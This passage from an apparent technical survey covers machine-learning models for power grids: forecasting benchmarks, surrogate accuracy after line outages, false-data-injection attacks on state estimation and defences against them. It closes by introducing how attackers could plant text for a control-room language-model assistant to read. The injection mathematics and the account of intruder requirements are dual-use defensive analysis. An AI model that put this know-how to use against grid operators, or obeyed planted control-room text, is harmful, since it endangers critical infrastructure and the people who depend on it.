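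Za'ter and Hodge (2026), in *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications*, reached a less favourable conclusion. They compared five foundation models, three transformers trained from scratch and two older kinds of neural network, using ERCOT data from 2017 for training and from 2018 for testing. The table gives day-ahead errors for some of these models as a percentage of the series' peak. The solar and wind columns show the error at sites in the training set, then at sites left out of it. The omitted sites, all in the north-east of the grid, were about 45% of the total.

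| Model | Load, zero-shot | Load, 20% of training data | Load, all training data | Solar, known → new sites | Wind, known → new sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM (foundation) | 7.77 | 5.11 | 2.82 | 3.71 → 4.73 | 3.84 → 4.55 |
| Chronos-Bolt (foundation) | 9.18 | 5.08 | 2.86 | 3.78 → 4.91 | 3.91 → 4.83 |
| Tiny Time Mixer (foundation) | 12.25 | 5.34 | 3.10 | 4.71 → 6.21 | 4.86 → 6.83 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | – | 6.81 | 3.18 | 3.91 → 6.11 | 4.08 → 5.32 |
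| LSTM (recurrent) | – | 9.15 | 3.76 | 6.71 → 12.35 | 6.85 → 11.42 |

Za'ter and Hodge consider the zero-shot errors far too high for grid operation. Pretraining still helped at new sites, where errors rose by about a quarter or less for TimesFM but nearly doubled for the recurrent network. In their tables, the older networks trained on all the local data have lower errors than foundation models given a fifth of it for load, solar and wind, although Za'ter and Hodge write that the foundation models often do better.

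Much of the disagreement between the two benchmarks probably comes from how much history each model received. Za'ter and Hodge supplied at most two days, too short to reveal a weekly cycle, while Obermeier and colleagues supplied at least a week for most series and used newer models. The ERCOT test is also less demanding than it appears, because its solar and wind outputs are simulated from weather data without the effects of iced blades or broken inverters, and its data end before the February 2021 winter storm that cut power to millions of Texans.

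### Weather inputs that are themselves forecasts

Tomorrow's temperature is one of the most useful inputs for predicting tomorrow's demand, but the operator has only a forecast of it. A test that uses recorded weather therefore assumes perfect forecasts. Kaljevic, Arzola and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Time Series Foundation Models for Load Forecasting Under Covariate Uncertainty*, measured how much this assumption matters. They compared four foundation models with four networks trained from scratch, using hourly load from ISO New England (2015–2019), an anonymous North American utility (1987–1991) and CAISO (2021–2025), with about three and a half years for training and one for testing.

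To imitate forecast error, they fitted a simple statistical model to each input series, measured the standard deviation σ of the model's errors, and added Gaussian noise of size λσ to the future values. At λ = 0, the forecasting model receives the true future values. The table gives the mean absolute percentage error for Chronos-2, before and after fine-tuning on local data, and for TimesNet, the best of the networks trained from scratch.

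| Dataset and model | No future inputs | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISO: Chronos-2, zero-shot | 2.72 | 2.47 | 2.76 | 3.25 | 5.65 |
| CAISO: Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 2.55 | 2.13 | 2.32 | 2.60 | 3.75 |
| CAISO: TimesNet | 3.08 | 2.40 | 2.43 | 2.50 | 3.72 |
| New England: Chronos-2, zero-shot | 3.44 | 1.92 | 2.21 | 2.80 | 9.14 |
| New England: Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 3.23 | 1.67 | 1.94 | 2.46 | 7.29 |
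| New England: TimesNet | 4.02 | 1.91 | 1.98 | 2.19 | 5.17 |
| Utility: Chronos-2, zero-shot | 2.86 | 2.31 | 2.43 | 2.62 | 5.47 |
| Utility: Chronos-2, fine-tuned | 2.69 | 1.99 | 2.21 | 2.58 | 5.62 |
| Utility: TimesNet | 3.14 | 2.24 | 2.32 | 2.47 | 5.33 |

With good inputs, the fine-tuned foundation model is the most accurate on all three datasets, but TimesNet is the most accurate when λ is 1 or higher. Kaljevic and colleagues suggest that this may be because TimesNet works with the dominant cycles in the data, which random noise disturbs less, but they did not test this explanation.

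The comparison with the first column, where the models get no future inputs, may matter more to a utility. On the CAISO data, fine-tuned Chronos-2 does slightly worse at λ = 1 than it does without future inputs, and at λ = 5 every model does worse with them on every dataset. A forecasting model should therefore be able to run without its weather input, and the utility needs a rule for when to drop that input.

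The noise is milder than real forecast error in one respect, because it is independent from hour to hour and so partly cancels over a day. A real temperature forecast that misses a heat wave can be too low all afternoon. Besides weather, the inputs include solar and wind generation in the CAISO set and the operator's day-ahead estimate of demand in the New England set. That estimate helps to explain the large gains on the New England set.

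Obermeier and colleagues used real forecasts instead. For the hours to be predicted, their models received the latest European weather forecast issued at least nine hours earlier, as they would in operation. Chronos-2 with the extra inputs ranked best, but its lead over Chronos-2 without them was not statistically significant across the 54 datasets, some of which depend little on the weather.

### Test data in the pretraining corpus

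All these scores are too good if the pretraining data included the test data, since the model may have memorised the outcomes. Suppose that 30% of the test windows leaked, and that the model's error is 2% on those and 6% on new data. The benchmark error will be 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8%, a fifth less than the 6% a utility should expect. Leakage is especially misleading for claims of robustness. A famous heat wave appears in many public datasets, so a test on it may measure memory instead of extrapolation.

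Kaljevic and colleagues found none of their datasets in the published lists of pretraining data. Direct copies are therefore unlikely, but the pretraining data could still include related series. Demand in New York during a hot week in 2019 is a good predictor of demand in New England that week, so a corpus that includes one contains information about the other. The surest way to prevent such leakage is to collect forecasts before the outcomes exist. TS-Arena, a live platform that Obermeier and colleagues describe, does this. It began with energy data, but it doesn't yet support weather inputs or offer a systematic comparison with tree-based methods.

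### Scenario generators and extremes

Planners who size reserves need data on extreme days more than on average ones. A generative model can match the mean, variance and daily shape of demand and still produce too few extreme days. For example, suppose daily deviations from normal demand have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A deviation above 4 occurs about once in 86 years if the deviations are Gaussian, but about once in 14 months if they follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom, rescaled to the same variance.

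Combinations of rare conditions are even easier to get wrong. If a generative model correctly reproduces the coldest 1% of days and the least windy 1% but treats them as independent, it will produce a day that is both only once every 10,000 days, or about 27 years. If one in five of the coldest days is in reality also among the least windy, such days occur once every 500 days.

Simulated training sets can have the same defect. Puech, Mazzonelli and colleagues (2026), in *GENCO*, criticise OPFData, a widely used collection of simulated grid states, because it multiplies each load by its own random factor between 0.8 and 1.2. With 100 equal loads, these factors largely cancel out, so total demand has a standard deviation of only 1.2%. A heat wave that raises every load by 15% would lie 13 standard deviations from the mean. Their own tool also applies a common factor taken from real demand profiles,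 which restores the variation in total demand. Its local factors are still independent, so the simulated data remain unlikely to capture a storm that affects one region but not the next.

Training objectives add to the problem because the loss is an average over examples, so an event that makes up 0.1% of them has little influence on it. A GAN's discriminator may hardly penalise the generator for never producing ice storms if every sample looks real.

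The simplest measure of tail coverage compares how often generated data and held-out real data exceed a high threshold u:

R(u) = P_generated(Y > u) / P_real(Y > u).

If R is 0.2, the generator produces a fifth of the extremes it should. The trouble is the denominator. An estimate based on k real exceedances has a relative error of about 1/√k, and two years of daily data contain on average only 0.7 days of the one-in-a-thousand kind. Analysts can instead choose a lower threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses above it,

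P(Y > u + z | Y > u) ≈ (1 + ξz/β)^(−1/ξ),

where β sets the scale and a larger ξ means a heavier tail. If ξ is clearly smaller for the generated data than for the real data, the generator's tail is too thin. For combinations, the analogous figure is the probability that one quantity is extreme when another is, such as the one in five above.

Conditioning a generative model on weather can help because weather records are much longer than load records. The developer trains the model to learn p(x | c), the distribution of load x given weather c, and then draws c from decades of observations or from a climate simulation. The model still has to extrapolate if its training data include no load records from weather similar to the requested c.

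A generative model may also fail to produce the conditions requested. In *A Unified Power-Grid Representation for Reuse Across Network Structures and Computational Tasks*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a diffusion model that generates grid states for a requested total load and number of running generators. On a 2,000-bus test grid, it produced a workable state for 56 of 60 requests. The load always matched because the software rescales every sample to the requested total, but the number of running generators came within one of the request in only 15 of the 56 cases. The requested loads were between 90% and 103% of the normal case, so the test did not cover extremes. The software also discards states with unacceptable voltages. This is sensible for the intended use but would remove the cases that a study of extremes needs.

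Reweighting puts more extremes into the training data than really occur and corrects for this afterwards. If p is the true distribution and q the altered one, then for any quantity g, such as the cost of a shortage,

E_p[g(X)] = E_q[g(X) p(X)/q(X)].

If extreme days are 1% of real days and 20% of training days, each generated extreme day has a weight of 0.05 and each ordinary day a weight of 1.24. The method adds no variety, however, because it only repeats events already in the data, such as one ice storm copied twenty times.

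Training on more difficult cases can also reduce accuracy on ordinary ones. The evidence comes from GENCO, a surrogate for grid calculations rather than a generative model. When Puech and colleagues replaced 10% of its training cases with cases at the limit of stability, its accuracy on such cases barely improved. Larger shares of difficult cases helped more but raised the errors on ordinary ones. Rare conditions did not always lead to large errors. In another experiment, only 0.007% of the lines in the data were overloaded, yet the model's mean error for lines at 100% to 110% of their rating was 0.4% of the rating. The model probably handled overloads better than cases at the limit of stability because an overloaded line obeys the same equations as any other line.

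### Grid models after a line opens

Surrogate models for power flow can become much less accurate when a line is disconnected. In *Robustness Analysis of AI Models in Critical Energy Systems*, Dogoulis, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) tested five models trained only on the intact 14-bus and 118-bus test grids. Disconnecting one line at random raised the mean squared error by a factor of 8 to 70, so the typical error grew about three to eight times. Including outages in the training data greatly reduced the problem. When only 10% of the training cases on the 14-bus grid had a line out, the largest model's error on unseen outages fell from 1.467 to 0.078, close to the 0.051 it had on the intact grid.

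GENCO removes most of this loss on average. It takes the network as it currently stands as an input and works in several steps. At each step it calculates the power imbalance at every bus in its draft solution, then corrects the draft. On the 118-bus grid, GENCO was trained with up to two elements out of service. Its mean imbalance, as a share of the average power at a bus, was 0.28% with the grid intact, 0.53% with one element out and 0.69% with two. The best competing neural model had imbalances of 4.2%, 6.4% and 7.3%.

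Puech and colleagues trained GENCO on a simulated 2,000-bus Texas grid with at most two elements out of service, then tested it with up to twenty out. Its median error was 2.85 times lower than that of the linear power-flow approximation with one element out, and still 1.5 times lower with twenty out. With ten out, 84% of buses had an imbalance below 1% of their net power, compared with 69% for the linear method.

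This is good evidence that performance declines gradually, with two reservations. The test removed elements at random across the grid and excluded cases that split it into islands, whereas a storm disables neighbouring lines and often isolates an area. The worst errors also remain very large. On the 118-bus benchmark, the maximum imbalance of every neural model, including GENCO, often exceeded several times the average power at a bus.

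Huang and colleagues' unified representation has a more extreme form of the same weakness. One fixed network encodes any grid, and a separately trained module calculates the power flow from the encoding. For each of several grids, they solved the same operating conditions with no line open, one open and two open. On a 25,000-bus grid not used in any training, the mean error in phase angle was 0.0038° in all three cases, but the maximum error rose from 0.072° to 28.4°.

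The large errors came from one of the 56 cases with one line open and two of the 56 with two lines open. In these cases, the outage left up to three buses only weakly connected to the rest of the network. Averaging hides such errors, since three buses with an error of 28.4° add 0.0034° to the mean over 25,000 buses, and almost nothing once the other 55 cases are included. Yet those buses are next to the outage, where an operator would be looking.

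Much of the accuracy also comes from conventional calculation. Huang and colleagues' module ends with four rounds of correction, each equivalent to one iteration of a standard power-flow method on the current network. Without these rounds, the mean angle error on the 25,000-bus grid was 0.585°, about 150 times the error with them.

### Wider data, fine-tuning and combined models

Widening the training data works well for outages because a solver can produce the missing cases. Puech and colleagues generated 200,000 power-flow cases for the 118-bus grid in under 20 minutes on 20 processor cores. No solver can compute how millions of customers will behave in a heat wave unlike any they have experienced, so developers of demand models have to use data from hotter regions or make assumptions. Developers can also train against a set of plausible distributions, though this somewhat reduces accuracy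 under ordinary conditions.

Fine-tuning needs data from the new condition, but often not much. GENCO did badly on grids it had not trained on. When trained only on a 118-bus grid, it had a mean imbalance per bus of about 0.3 MVA on that grid, 49 MVA on a 57-bus grid and 870 MVA on a 500-bus grid. A version pretrained on 100 pieces of other grids also did badly on the 118-bus grid, with a mean imbalance of 11.07 MW, compared with 2.30 MW for the linear approximation. Fine-tuning on 1,000 cases from that grid cut the imbalance to 1.93 MW, and fine-tuning on 10,000 cases cut it to 0.27 MW. A model trained from scratch on the same 10,000 cases had a mean imbalance of 0.92 MW, but with 250,000 cases, training from scratch worked better than fine-tuning.

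GENCO was less accurate on real data than on simulated data. On simulated states of a 1,200-bus model of Hydro-Québec's transmission grid, its mean imbalance was 1.1 MW, compared with 2.89 MW for the linear method. On states derived from the utility's 2024 SCADA readings, after fine-tuning on 15,000 of them, its mean imbalance was 3.36 MW, compared with 2.90 MW for the linear method. Even with most of a year's half-hourly records, GENCO came close to the accuracy of this simple approximation but did not match it, although it also calculates voltages, which the linear method does not.

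Fine-tuning may also make a model depend more heavily on inputs that were reliable in the training data. On the anonymous utility's data, fine-tuning improved Chronos-2's performance for λ up to 1 but made it slightly worse at λ = 5. This reversal did not occur on the other two datasets, so it is only weak evidence.

Combining models helps if they fail at different times. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust, How to Distill*, compared TimesFM and Chronos on weather data rather than grid data, though weather drives much of the grid's behaviour. The models' errors were only partly correlated (0.52). TimesFM had a lower root mean squared error overall (0.86, against 1.52 for Chronos), but Chronos was better in 28.5% of the test windows and in 35.8% of the calm ones.

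A plain average would waste this advantage. If the errors are unbiased and 0.52 is the correlation between them with their signs, the average of the two forecasts has an error of

½ √(0.86² + 1.52² + 2 × 0.52 × 0.86 × 1.52) ≈ 1.05,

which is worse than TimesFM alone. The best fixed weight for Chronos would be only about 3.5%. Dey and colleagues therefore train a small network to choose the weights afresh for each window, using the recent variability, level and trend of the series and the uncertainty that each model reports. They use the weighted forecasts to train a much smaller model, and they reduce the influence of the large models where those are uncertain or disagree.

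The weights given to each model are based on past errors, so they can become unsuitable when conditions change. In a record heat wave, the models may also fail together if none of their training data include such heat.

### Updating and the risk of learning faults

Continual updating, in which the developer regularly refits the model to the latest data, keeps up with changes that a single fine-tuning would miss, such as a region adding rooftop panels every month. There is little evidence of how well this works in grids. The three forecasting benchmarks above fit each model at most once and never update it afterward. Obermeier and colleagues cite work in which frequent retraining was often unnecessary, but they say distribution shifts may require it.

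A simple case shows the dangers. Let m be a model's estimate of a constant load, and let each day's reading y move the estimate by a fraction α of the error:

m_new = m + α(y − m).

Suppose the meter begins to drift upwards by d each day. The gap between the reading and the estimate then settles at d/α. With d = 0.1 MW and α = 0.1, the gap is 1 MW. After 300 days the meter reads 30 MW too high, but the model still appears accurate to within 1 MW. A frozen model's estimate would differ from the reading by 30 MW by then, and someone would probably investigate. The same risk applies if an intruder changes the readings slowly enough.

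A genuine rise in demand would look the same in this one series. To distinguish the two, the utility needs other evidence, such as readings from neighbouring meters, the area's energy balance or a site visit. It can also run a frozen copy of the model alongside the updated one. A widening gap between their forecasts shows that something has changed, but not whether the cause is the demand or the meter.

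Updating also weakens what the model learned from rare events. With α = 0.1, a reading from 90 days ago has less than a ten-thousandth of the weight of the latest one, so a January cold spell has almost no influence by midsummer. Neural networks forget less regularly, but they can also lose accuracy on conditions missing from recent training data. A developer can counter this by adding stored examples of past extremes to every update and by testing each new version on a fixed set of them before release. The stored examples also need checking, because a faulty record would affect every later version of the model.

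## Manipulated measurements

An intruder who alters several readings together can keep them consistent with one another and so pass the bad-data test. Let z be the honest readings and c the error that the intruder wants to cause in the estimated state. If the intruder adds Hc to the readings, the estimate becomes

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c,

and the residual becomes

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂ = r.

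The estimate moves by c, but the residual, and therefore J, does not change. A stricter threshold doesn't help, because it would reject unaltered readings as often as manipulated ones.

In a simple example, three identical lines join two buses and a reference bus in a triangle. The state consists of the phase angles at the two buses, in convenient units. The first meter measures the flow from bus 1 to the reference bus, the second the flow from bus 2 to the reference bus, and the third the flow from bus 1 to bus 2. The rows of H are therefore (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The meters are equally precise.

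| Change | Readings | Estimated state | Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.0, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0 |
| First reading raised by 0.3 | 1.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 1.2, 0.7 | 0.1, −0.1, −0.1 |
| First and third raised by 0.3 | 1.3, 0.6, 0.7 | 1.3, 0.6 | 0, 0, 0 |

If each meter has a standard deviation of 0.02, changing only the first reading gives J = 75, far above the 95% threshold of 3.8 for one degree of freedom. Changing the first and third readings together gives J = 0, the same as for the unaltered readings. The operator then sees a flow of 1.3 on a line that carries 1.0.

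Securing any two of these meters would determine both unknowns and rule out the attack. On a real grid, the operator would have to secure at least as many readings as the state has unknowns. The tamper-proof and encrypted equipment for this is expensive, as Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) point out in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*.

A generative model that uses the falsified readings, or the state estimated from them, starts from the same error. When such a model reconstructs the whole grid state, the readings pull its samples towards x + c, and the learned prior offsets this pull only if x + c is unusual. The prior would do little to correct a false increase in load that resembles the increase on an ordinary warm afternoon.

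### What the intruder needs

The attack assumes that the intruder can change every reading that depends on c. For example, a false angle at a bus with five metered lines alters 11 readings: the five line flows, the injection at the bus and the injections at its five neighbours. The intruder has to change all of them in the same scan. The intruder also has to know H, which depends on which lines are in service, their electrical constants and where the meters are. With the full AC equations, the change that goes undetected also depends on the grid's present state.

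Historical data can replace some of this knowledge. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, consider an intruder who sits between the substations and the control centre, can replace the telemetry and has old SCADA records but no grid model. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, expect such attacks to work less well when the records are few, inaccurate or out of date, or when the intruder reaches only some of the meters. However, grid monitoring runs continuously, so an intruder may be able to watch it for a long time, according to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), written for an IEEE task force.

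Capable attackers do target power grids. *GenAI-FDIA* (Razzaque and Hira, 2026) cites the 2015 outages in Ukraine among other intrusions, but describes real attacks as rare and concealed, so the evidence here comes almost entirely from simulations.

### Adversarial examples that obey power flow

Falsified grid readings have to satisfy the power-flow equations, or the residual test will flag them, and they also have to preserve the false state the intruder wanted. They are therefore more constrained than adversarial examples against an image classifier, which only have to look unchanged to a person.

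Zografopoulos and colleagues describe a comparison in which a standard image attack, made stronger in steps, soon fooled an image classifier with little visible change. The same method rarely fooled a neural detector of false grid data before the residual crossed the alarm threshold. Later attacks restrict the extra change to the form that leaves no residual, and they evade both the neural detector and the residual test. However, making that change large enough to fool the detector more often tends to weaken the original attack.

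Forecasting models have less protection, because no power-flow equation links tomorrow's temperature forecast to the other inputs of a demand model. A false temperature therefore leaves no residual for the operator to test.

Accurate inputs can also cause large errors. Parker (2026), in *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model*, searched for valid operating conditions in which CANOS-PF, a neural surrogate for AC power flow, makes large errors. Parker trained the surrogate, which has about 7.5 million parameters, on 48,600 solved cases of a 14-bus grid. An optimiser then held the loads fixed and varied the generators' outputs and voltage settings within their limits to find the largest gap between the surrogate's answer and the exact solution.

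The largest errors were 0.08 per unit in voltage (8% of nominal) and 3.7 per unit in reactive power, the part of the power that supports voltage. On this grid's usual base of 100 MVA, 3.7 per unit is 370 MVAr, more than the whole grid's active load of 259 MW. Voltage errors tended to be larger in the dangerous direction, where the surrogate predicted a healthy voltage but the true one was low.

A second search looked for the smallest change to a training case that would make the surrogate predict an acceptable voltage (at least 0.94) at a bus where the true voltage was 0.90 or less. It succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts, usually by changing only one or two inputs. In one case, moving the voltage setting at a single bus by 0.04 was enough. On the inputs from both searches, the surrogate's mean squared error averaged 0.7, compared with 0.0003 on the training data.

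This search requires a copy of the model, which an outside attacker may not have, but an operator could reach the same conditions by accident. The 26 failed attempts don't show that the surrogate is safe in those cases, because the optimiser searches only locally. Parker expects worse errors if the loads can vary too. Many of the bad inputs had generator voltages near their lower limit, so Parker suggests adding more such cases to the training data. CANOS-PF is not a generative model, and nobody seems to have published a comparable search on a generative model of grid states.

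### False data from twenty generative models

Developers of detectors need examples of attacks, and real ones are scarce. Razzaque and Hira compared 20 generative architectures as sources of synthetic attacks. The architectures included GANs, variational autoencoders, normalising flows, diffusion models and hybrids, and half had an extra step meant to enforce physical limits. The table gives the share of attacks that passed the residual test and the share that passed a learned detector. The learned detector compresses and reconstructs readings and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. Its threshold allows false alarms on about 5% of normal data.

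| Test system | Passed the residual test | Passed the learned detector |
|---|---|---|
| 14-bus, linear model | 86.6–100% | 0–7.4% |
| 30-bus, linear model | 100% for the ten physics-constrained versions, after a correction | 0% |
| 14-bus, full AC model | 100% | 23.6–93.5% |

The rates in the first column partly reflect a lenient threshold, which Razzaque and Hira set from data. For the 30-bus grid it was 330,000, whereas the chi-squared distribution would give a 95% threshold of about 58 for 71 readings and 29 unknowns. This suggests that the simulated readings fit the grid model, or the assumed meter errors, very poorly. The rates therefore don't reliably indicate what would happen in a control room that uses the standard threshold. Many of the attacks were also implausible. On the 14-bus linear system, only 21% to 64% of each model's output passed simple checks of power balance and voltage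 limits.

It is unclear from Razzaque and Hira's experiment whether limited knowledge of the network makes an attacker easier to detect. They say in their abstract that it does, but they don't give evasion rates for each level of knowledge. Their detailed results instead give the distance between the generated data and a reference set. In all nine comparisons, this distance grew as the attacker's knowledge rose from none to three-quarters of the network model. For one normalising flow on the 30-bus grid, it rose from 9.3 with no knowledge to 352 with full knowledge.

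The results are more useful as a warning about how to test detectors. The learned detector looks nearly perfect on both linear systems, but on the AC system it missed most attacks from more than half of the architectures. A developer who tested it only on one linear system would have been far too confident in it.

Flawed attack data can have the same effect. On the 30-bus grid, a scaling error initially spoiled most of the physics-constrained versions, and in seven of the ten at most 26% of attacks passed the residual test. After Razzaque and Hira corrected the error, all the attacks passed. The software error would have made the residual test look better at detecting attacks than it was. Razzaque and Hira also found that some earlier work compared clean readings and attacks in different units, which made the threshold meaningless. Their own data come from simulators too, so good performance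 against these attacks would still need confirmation on field recordings.

### Synthetic readings with too little noise

The defences below try to detect false readings, clean them or make the intruder's knowledge outdated. In the grid tests described here, they protect state estimators and classifiers, not generative models.

Liu and colleagues exploit a weakness of learned attacks. A network trained to minimise squared error learns to output the average of the values that fit its input,

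G(u) = E[z | u],

where u is the input and z the full set of readings. Meters' random errors mostly cancel in this average, so the synthetic readings are too clean. In honest data, J should be close to m − n. On a 118-bus grid with 591 readings and 235 unknowns, its median was 355 for honest data but only 8 to 16 for three kinds of learned attack. The usual test never flags this, because it raises an alarm only when J is too high.

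The remedy is to add a lower threshold. Liu and colleagues set both thresholds from 1,200 normal snapshots so that 2.5% fell above the upper one and 2.5% below the lower one. The new test caught 89% to 93% of attacks on a 14-bus grid and 99% on the 118-bus grid, compared with at most 5% for the usual test. It also flagged about 4% of normal snapshots on both grids, similar to the usual test at the same setting. If the estimator ran once a minute, that would mean nearly 60 false alarms a day, so an operator would probably want stricter thresholds or several suspicious snapshots in a row before acting.

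The test detects fewer attacks when the noise is less regular. On the 14-bus grid, with one of the three attacks retrained for each kind of noise, the detection rate was at least 97.7% for Gaussian noise of various sizes. It fell to 88% for uniform noise, 76% for heavy-tailed noise and 70% for noise correlated between meters, with false alarm rates between 4.3% and 6.4%. A classifier trained on 100 examples each of normal and attacked residuals caught about 99% of attacks in all these cases, but its false alarm rate was 6% to 10%. It also needs examples of the attack, which a utility is unlikely to have in advance.

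Of the three attacks, only one used a generative model, a GAN combined with an autoencoder. The test doesn't help against the original attack, which adds Hc to real readings and so keeps their noise. Liu and colleagues leave to future work the problem of attackers who adapt to the test. They did check whether stopping an attack model's training early would help it evade both thresholds, and it didn't. Whenever the usual test caught 6% or less, the new one still caught at least 73%. An attacker who reproduced realistic meter noise would be much harder to detect.

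A low J can also have harmless causes. If a utility replaces missing measurements with smoothed reconstructions and passes them to the state estimator, these values may have too little noise and set off the alarm, unless the software marks them as filled in.

### Null-space methods

In some grids, a particular combination of changes to the state hardly alters any meter reading. An intruder can therefore cause a large error in the state estimate by changing readings by amounts small enough to pass for meter noise. Li and colleagues simulated such attacks and shifted the estimated state by more than 5% without raising the residual.

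Their detector learns the normal relations between readings from recent data, without needing H. It collects snapshots over a period and finds the few patterns that explain most of the variation. The remaining directions, which normal operation barely uses, approximate the null space of Hᵀ. If the columns of U span those directions, the detector calculates

s = ‖UUᵀz̃‖

for each prepared snapshot z̃, and raises an alarm when s is large. In the three-meter example, the normal relation is that the first reading equals the sum of the other two, and s measures how far a snapshot departs from it.

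Li and colleagues divide each whole snapshot by its overall size and then subtract the average snapshot. This preserves the relation between the three readings, which the common practice of rescaling each meter's readings by their own standard deviation would break.

A change of exactly the form Hc has no component along the true null space, as derived at the start of this section, so the method relies on the intruder's knowledge being imperfect. Li and colleagues show that if an intruder learns the relations from t noisy snapshots with meter noise σ, the part of the attack that violates the true relations is proportional to σ/√t, so four times as much data halves it. An intruder who collects data for longer, or who has obtained the grid model, would leave much less to detect.

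In simulations on grids of 14 to 118 buses, the detector responded clearly to attacks that an Isolation Forest, a standard outlier detector, missed completely. It worked with meter noise up to about 0.01 per unit, roughly the level of typical PMUs. At noise of about 0.08 per unit, an intruder could shift the state by 5% undetected. On the 14-bus grid, detection declined only a little with up to five meters missing. The detector also worked with the full AC equations, though its scores for normal data became more erratic.

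Li and colleagues calculated these attacks without using a generative model. They summarise performance with F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, and give no separate false-alarm rate. This omission is significant because the method sets its threshold by splitting the snapshots in each period into two groups by score, so it might label some normal snapshots suspicious even when there is no attack. A line outage also changes the normal relations, so the detector could raise false alarms until it has updated them.

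### Diffusion purification

Purification is meant to remove a manipulation rather than detect it. The method comes from image classification. A diffusion model adds enough random noise to the input to mask a small adversarial change, then denoises the result, which goes to the downstream model.

The earlier voltage example, with a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation s of 0.01, shows both the benefit and the danger. Suppose that the purifier adds noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.02. If both distributions are Gaussian, the cleaned value keeps on average a fraction

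s²/(s² + σ²) = 0.2

of the original deviation from 1.00. An adversarial change of 0.005 shrinks to 0.001. But a real voltage dip to 0.90 also shrinks, and the downstream model receives about 0.98.

Purification removes much less of a coordinated falsification. If the false readings follow a pattern that varies a lot in normal operation, such as total load, s might be 0.05 for that pattern, and the purifier then keeps 86% of the change. Denoising moves readings towards plausible grid states, but readings altered by Hc may already describe one. Purification is therefore better suited to small changes that exploit quirks of a neural network than to false readings that describe a plausible grid state.

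Published grid tests of purification are hard to find, so its detection gains, false alarms and resistance to adapting attackers in this setting are unknown. The closest evidence comes from Pei and colleagues' work on bad readings, although their method doesn't add noise to mask an attacker's changes. Zografopoulos and colleagues class input-cleaning methods as static defences, which stay the same after installation and which an attacker can learn to evade by probing. The random noise in purification makes this harder, but an attacker with a copy of the purifier could still look for changes that survive it on average.

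### Moving-target defence

Some transmission lines have devices that can adjust the line's reactance, which sets the constant bᵢⱼ and hence H. Operators normally use these devices to shift power between lines. In moving-target defence, operators also use them to make small changes in reactance so that an intruder's knowledge of H goes out of date.

In the three-meter example, if the operator raises the constant of the line between buses 1 and 2 from 1 to 1.2 and the angles stay the same, the correct third reading becomes 0.48. An intruder who still adds 0.3 to the first and third readings leaves residuals of about 0.02, and J is 2.3, below the threshold of 3.8. Raising the constant by 50% instead would increase J to 10.2 and expose the attack. An intruder who added 0.3 to each of the first two readings would still go undetected, because this doesn't alter the flow on the adjusted line. The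 operator therefore has to choose the right lines and change them by enough.

Large line changes cost money because they move the grid away from its cheapest operating point. Chen and colleagues therefore combine small line changes with a pool of ten neural detectors that vote. Each detector starts from a randomly altered copy of one model and trains on different data, so an input that fools one is less likely to fool the others. The table shows the share of adversarial attacks that each of several defences caught.

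| Defence | 14-bus | 30-bus | 118-bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of four fixed defences, including adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random changes to a detector's parameters | 88.0% | 91.8% | 79.8% |
| An existing method that combines several detectors | 84.4% | 72.3% | 91.5% |
| Small line changes alone | 9% | 2% | 5% |
| Small line changes and the new detector pool | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

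On the 14-bus grid, the detector pool alone caught 94.2% of attacks, with six of its ten members trained on adversarial examples. Combining it with small line changes raised this to over 99% with only one member trained this way, and increased generation costs by 0.1%. Large line changes with the residual test alone also caught over 99%, but increased generation costs by 1.6%. The combined defence was also over 99% accurate on a mixture of normal readings and ordinary false data, though Chen and colleagues don't give a separate false-alarm rate.

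The contrast between 0% and 99% overstates the advantage. The attacker in the first row knew the current detector and adapted to it, while the attacks on the combined defence used the grid model and base detector from before the change. The result shows that outdated knowledge is of little use, but not what happens if an intruder learns the new settings, for example by breaking into the system that chooses them. Zografopoulos and colleagues recommend moving-target defence as a promising answer to adapting attackers, but two of them helped develop Chen and colleagues' method.

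The defence depends largely on how quickly an intruder can learn. Chen and colleagues cite earlier estimates that changes every few hours would be frequent enough. Building their detector pool took about 26 minutes on the 14-bus grid, so the pool could be ready in time. The protected detectors were classifiers and an optimisation method produced the attacks, so the experiment involved no generative model.

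Repetition is another weakness. A conventional optimiser chooses the same line changes whenever similar conditions return, and an intruder could learn the pattern. To avoid this, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion*, use diffusion models to propose many different sets of changes for the same conditions. The models first choose the lines, then the size of each change, and finally adjust the changes together. Training gives more weight to examples that score well on

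detectability − λ × added generation cost,

where λ sets how much the operator cares about cost. On 118-bus and 300-bus grids, the proposals were about as likely to be workable as those of conventional optimisers, scored higher and took roughly a tenth of the computing time. The operator can then screen them and pick one that suits the devices available at the time.

Here the generative model is part of the defence. It bases its proposals on the current loads, so falsified load readings could lead it to suggest costly or ineffective changes. The screening would need load data that the intruder can't reach.

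Moving-target defence may also disturb other models. For a surrogate trained on a fixed network, a changed reactance is like a milder line outage. Chen and colleagues retrain their detectors after every change for this reason. A utility that also uses a surrogate or a generative model of grid states would have to retrain it or give it the new line settings as an input.

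## Manipulated text and language-model errors in control rooms

A control-room assistant built on a language model reads tickets, procedures and alarm messages as well as measurements. An attacker can therefore try to mislead it by writing text that it will read, without tampering with a meter. The assistant can also make serious mistakes without an attack.

### One request from question to recommendation

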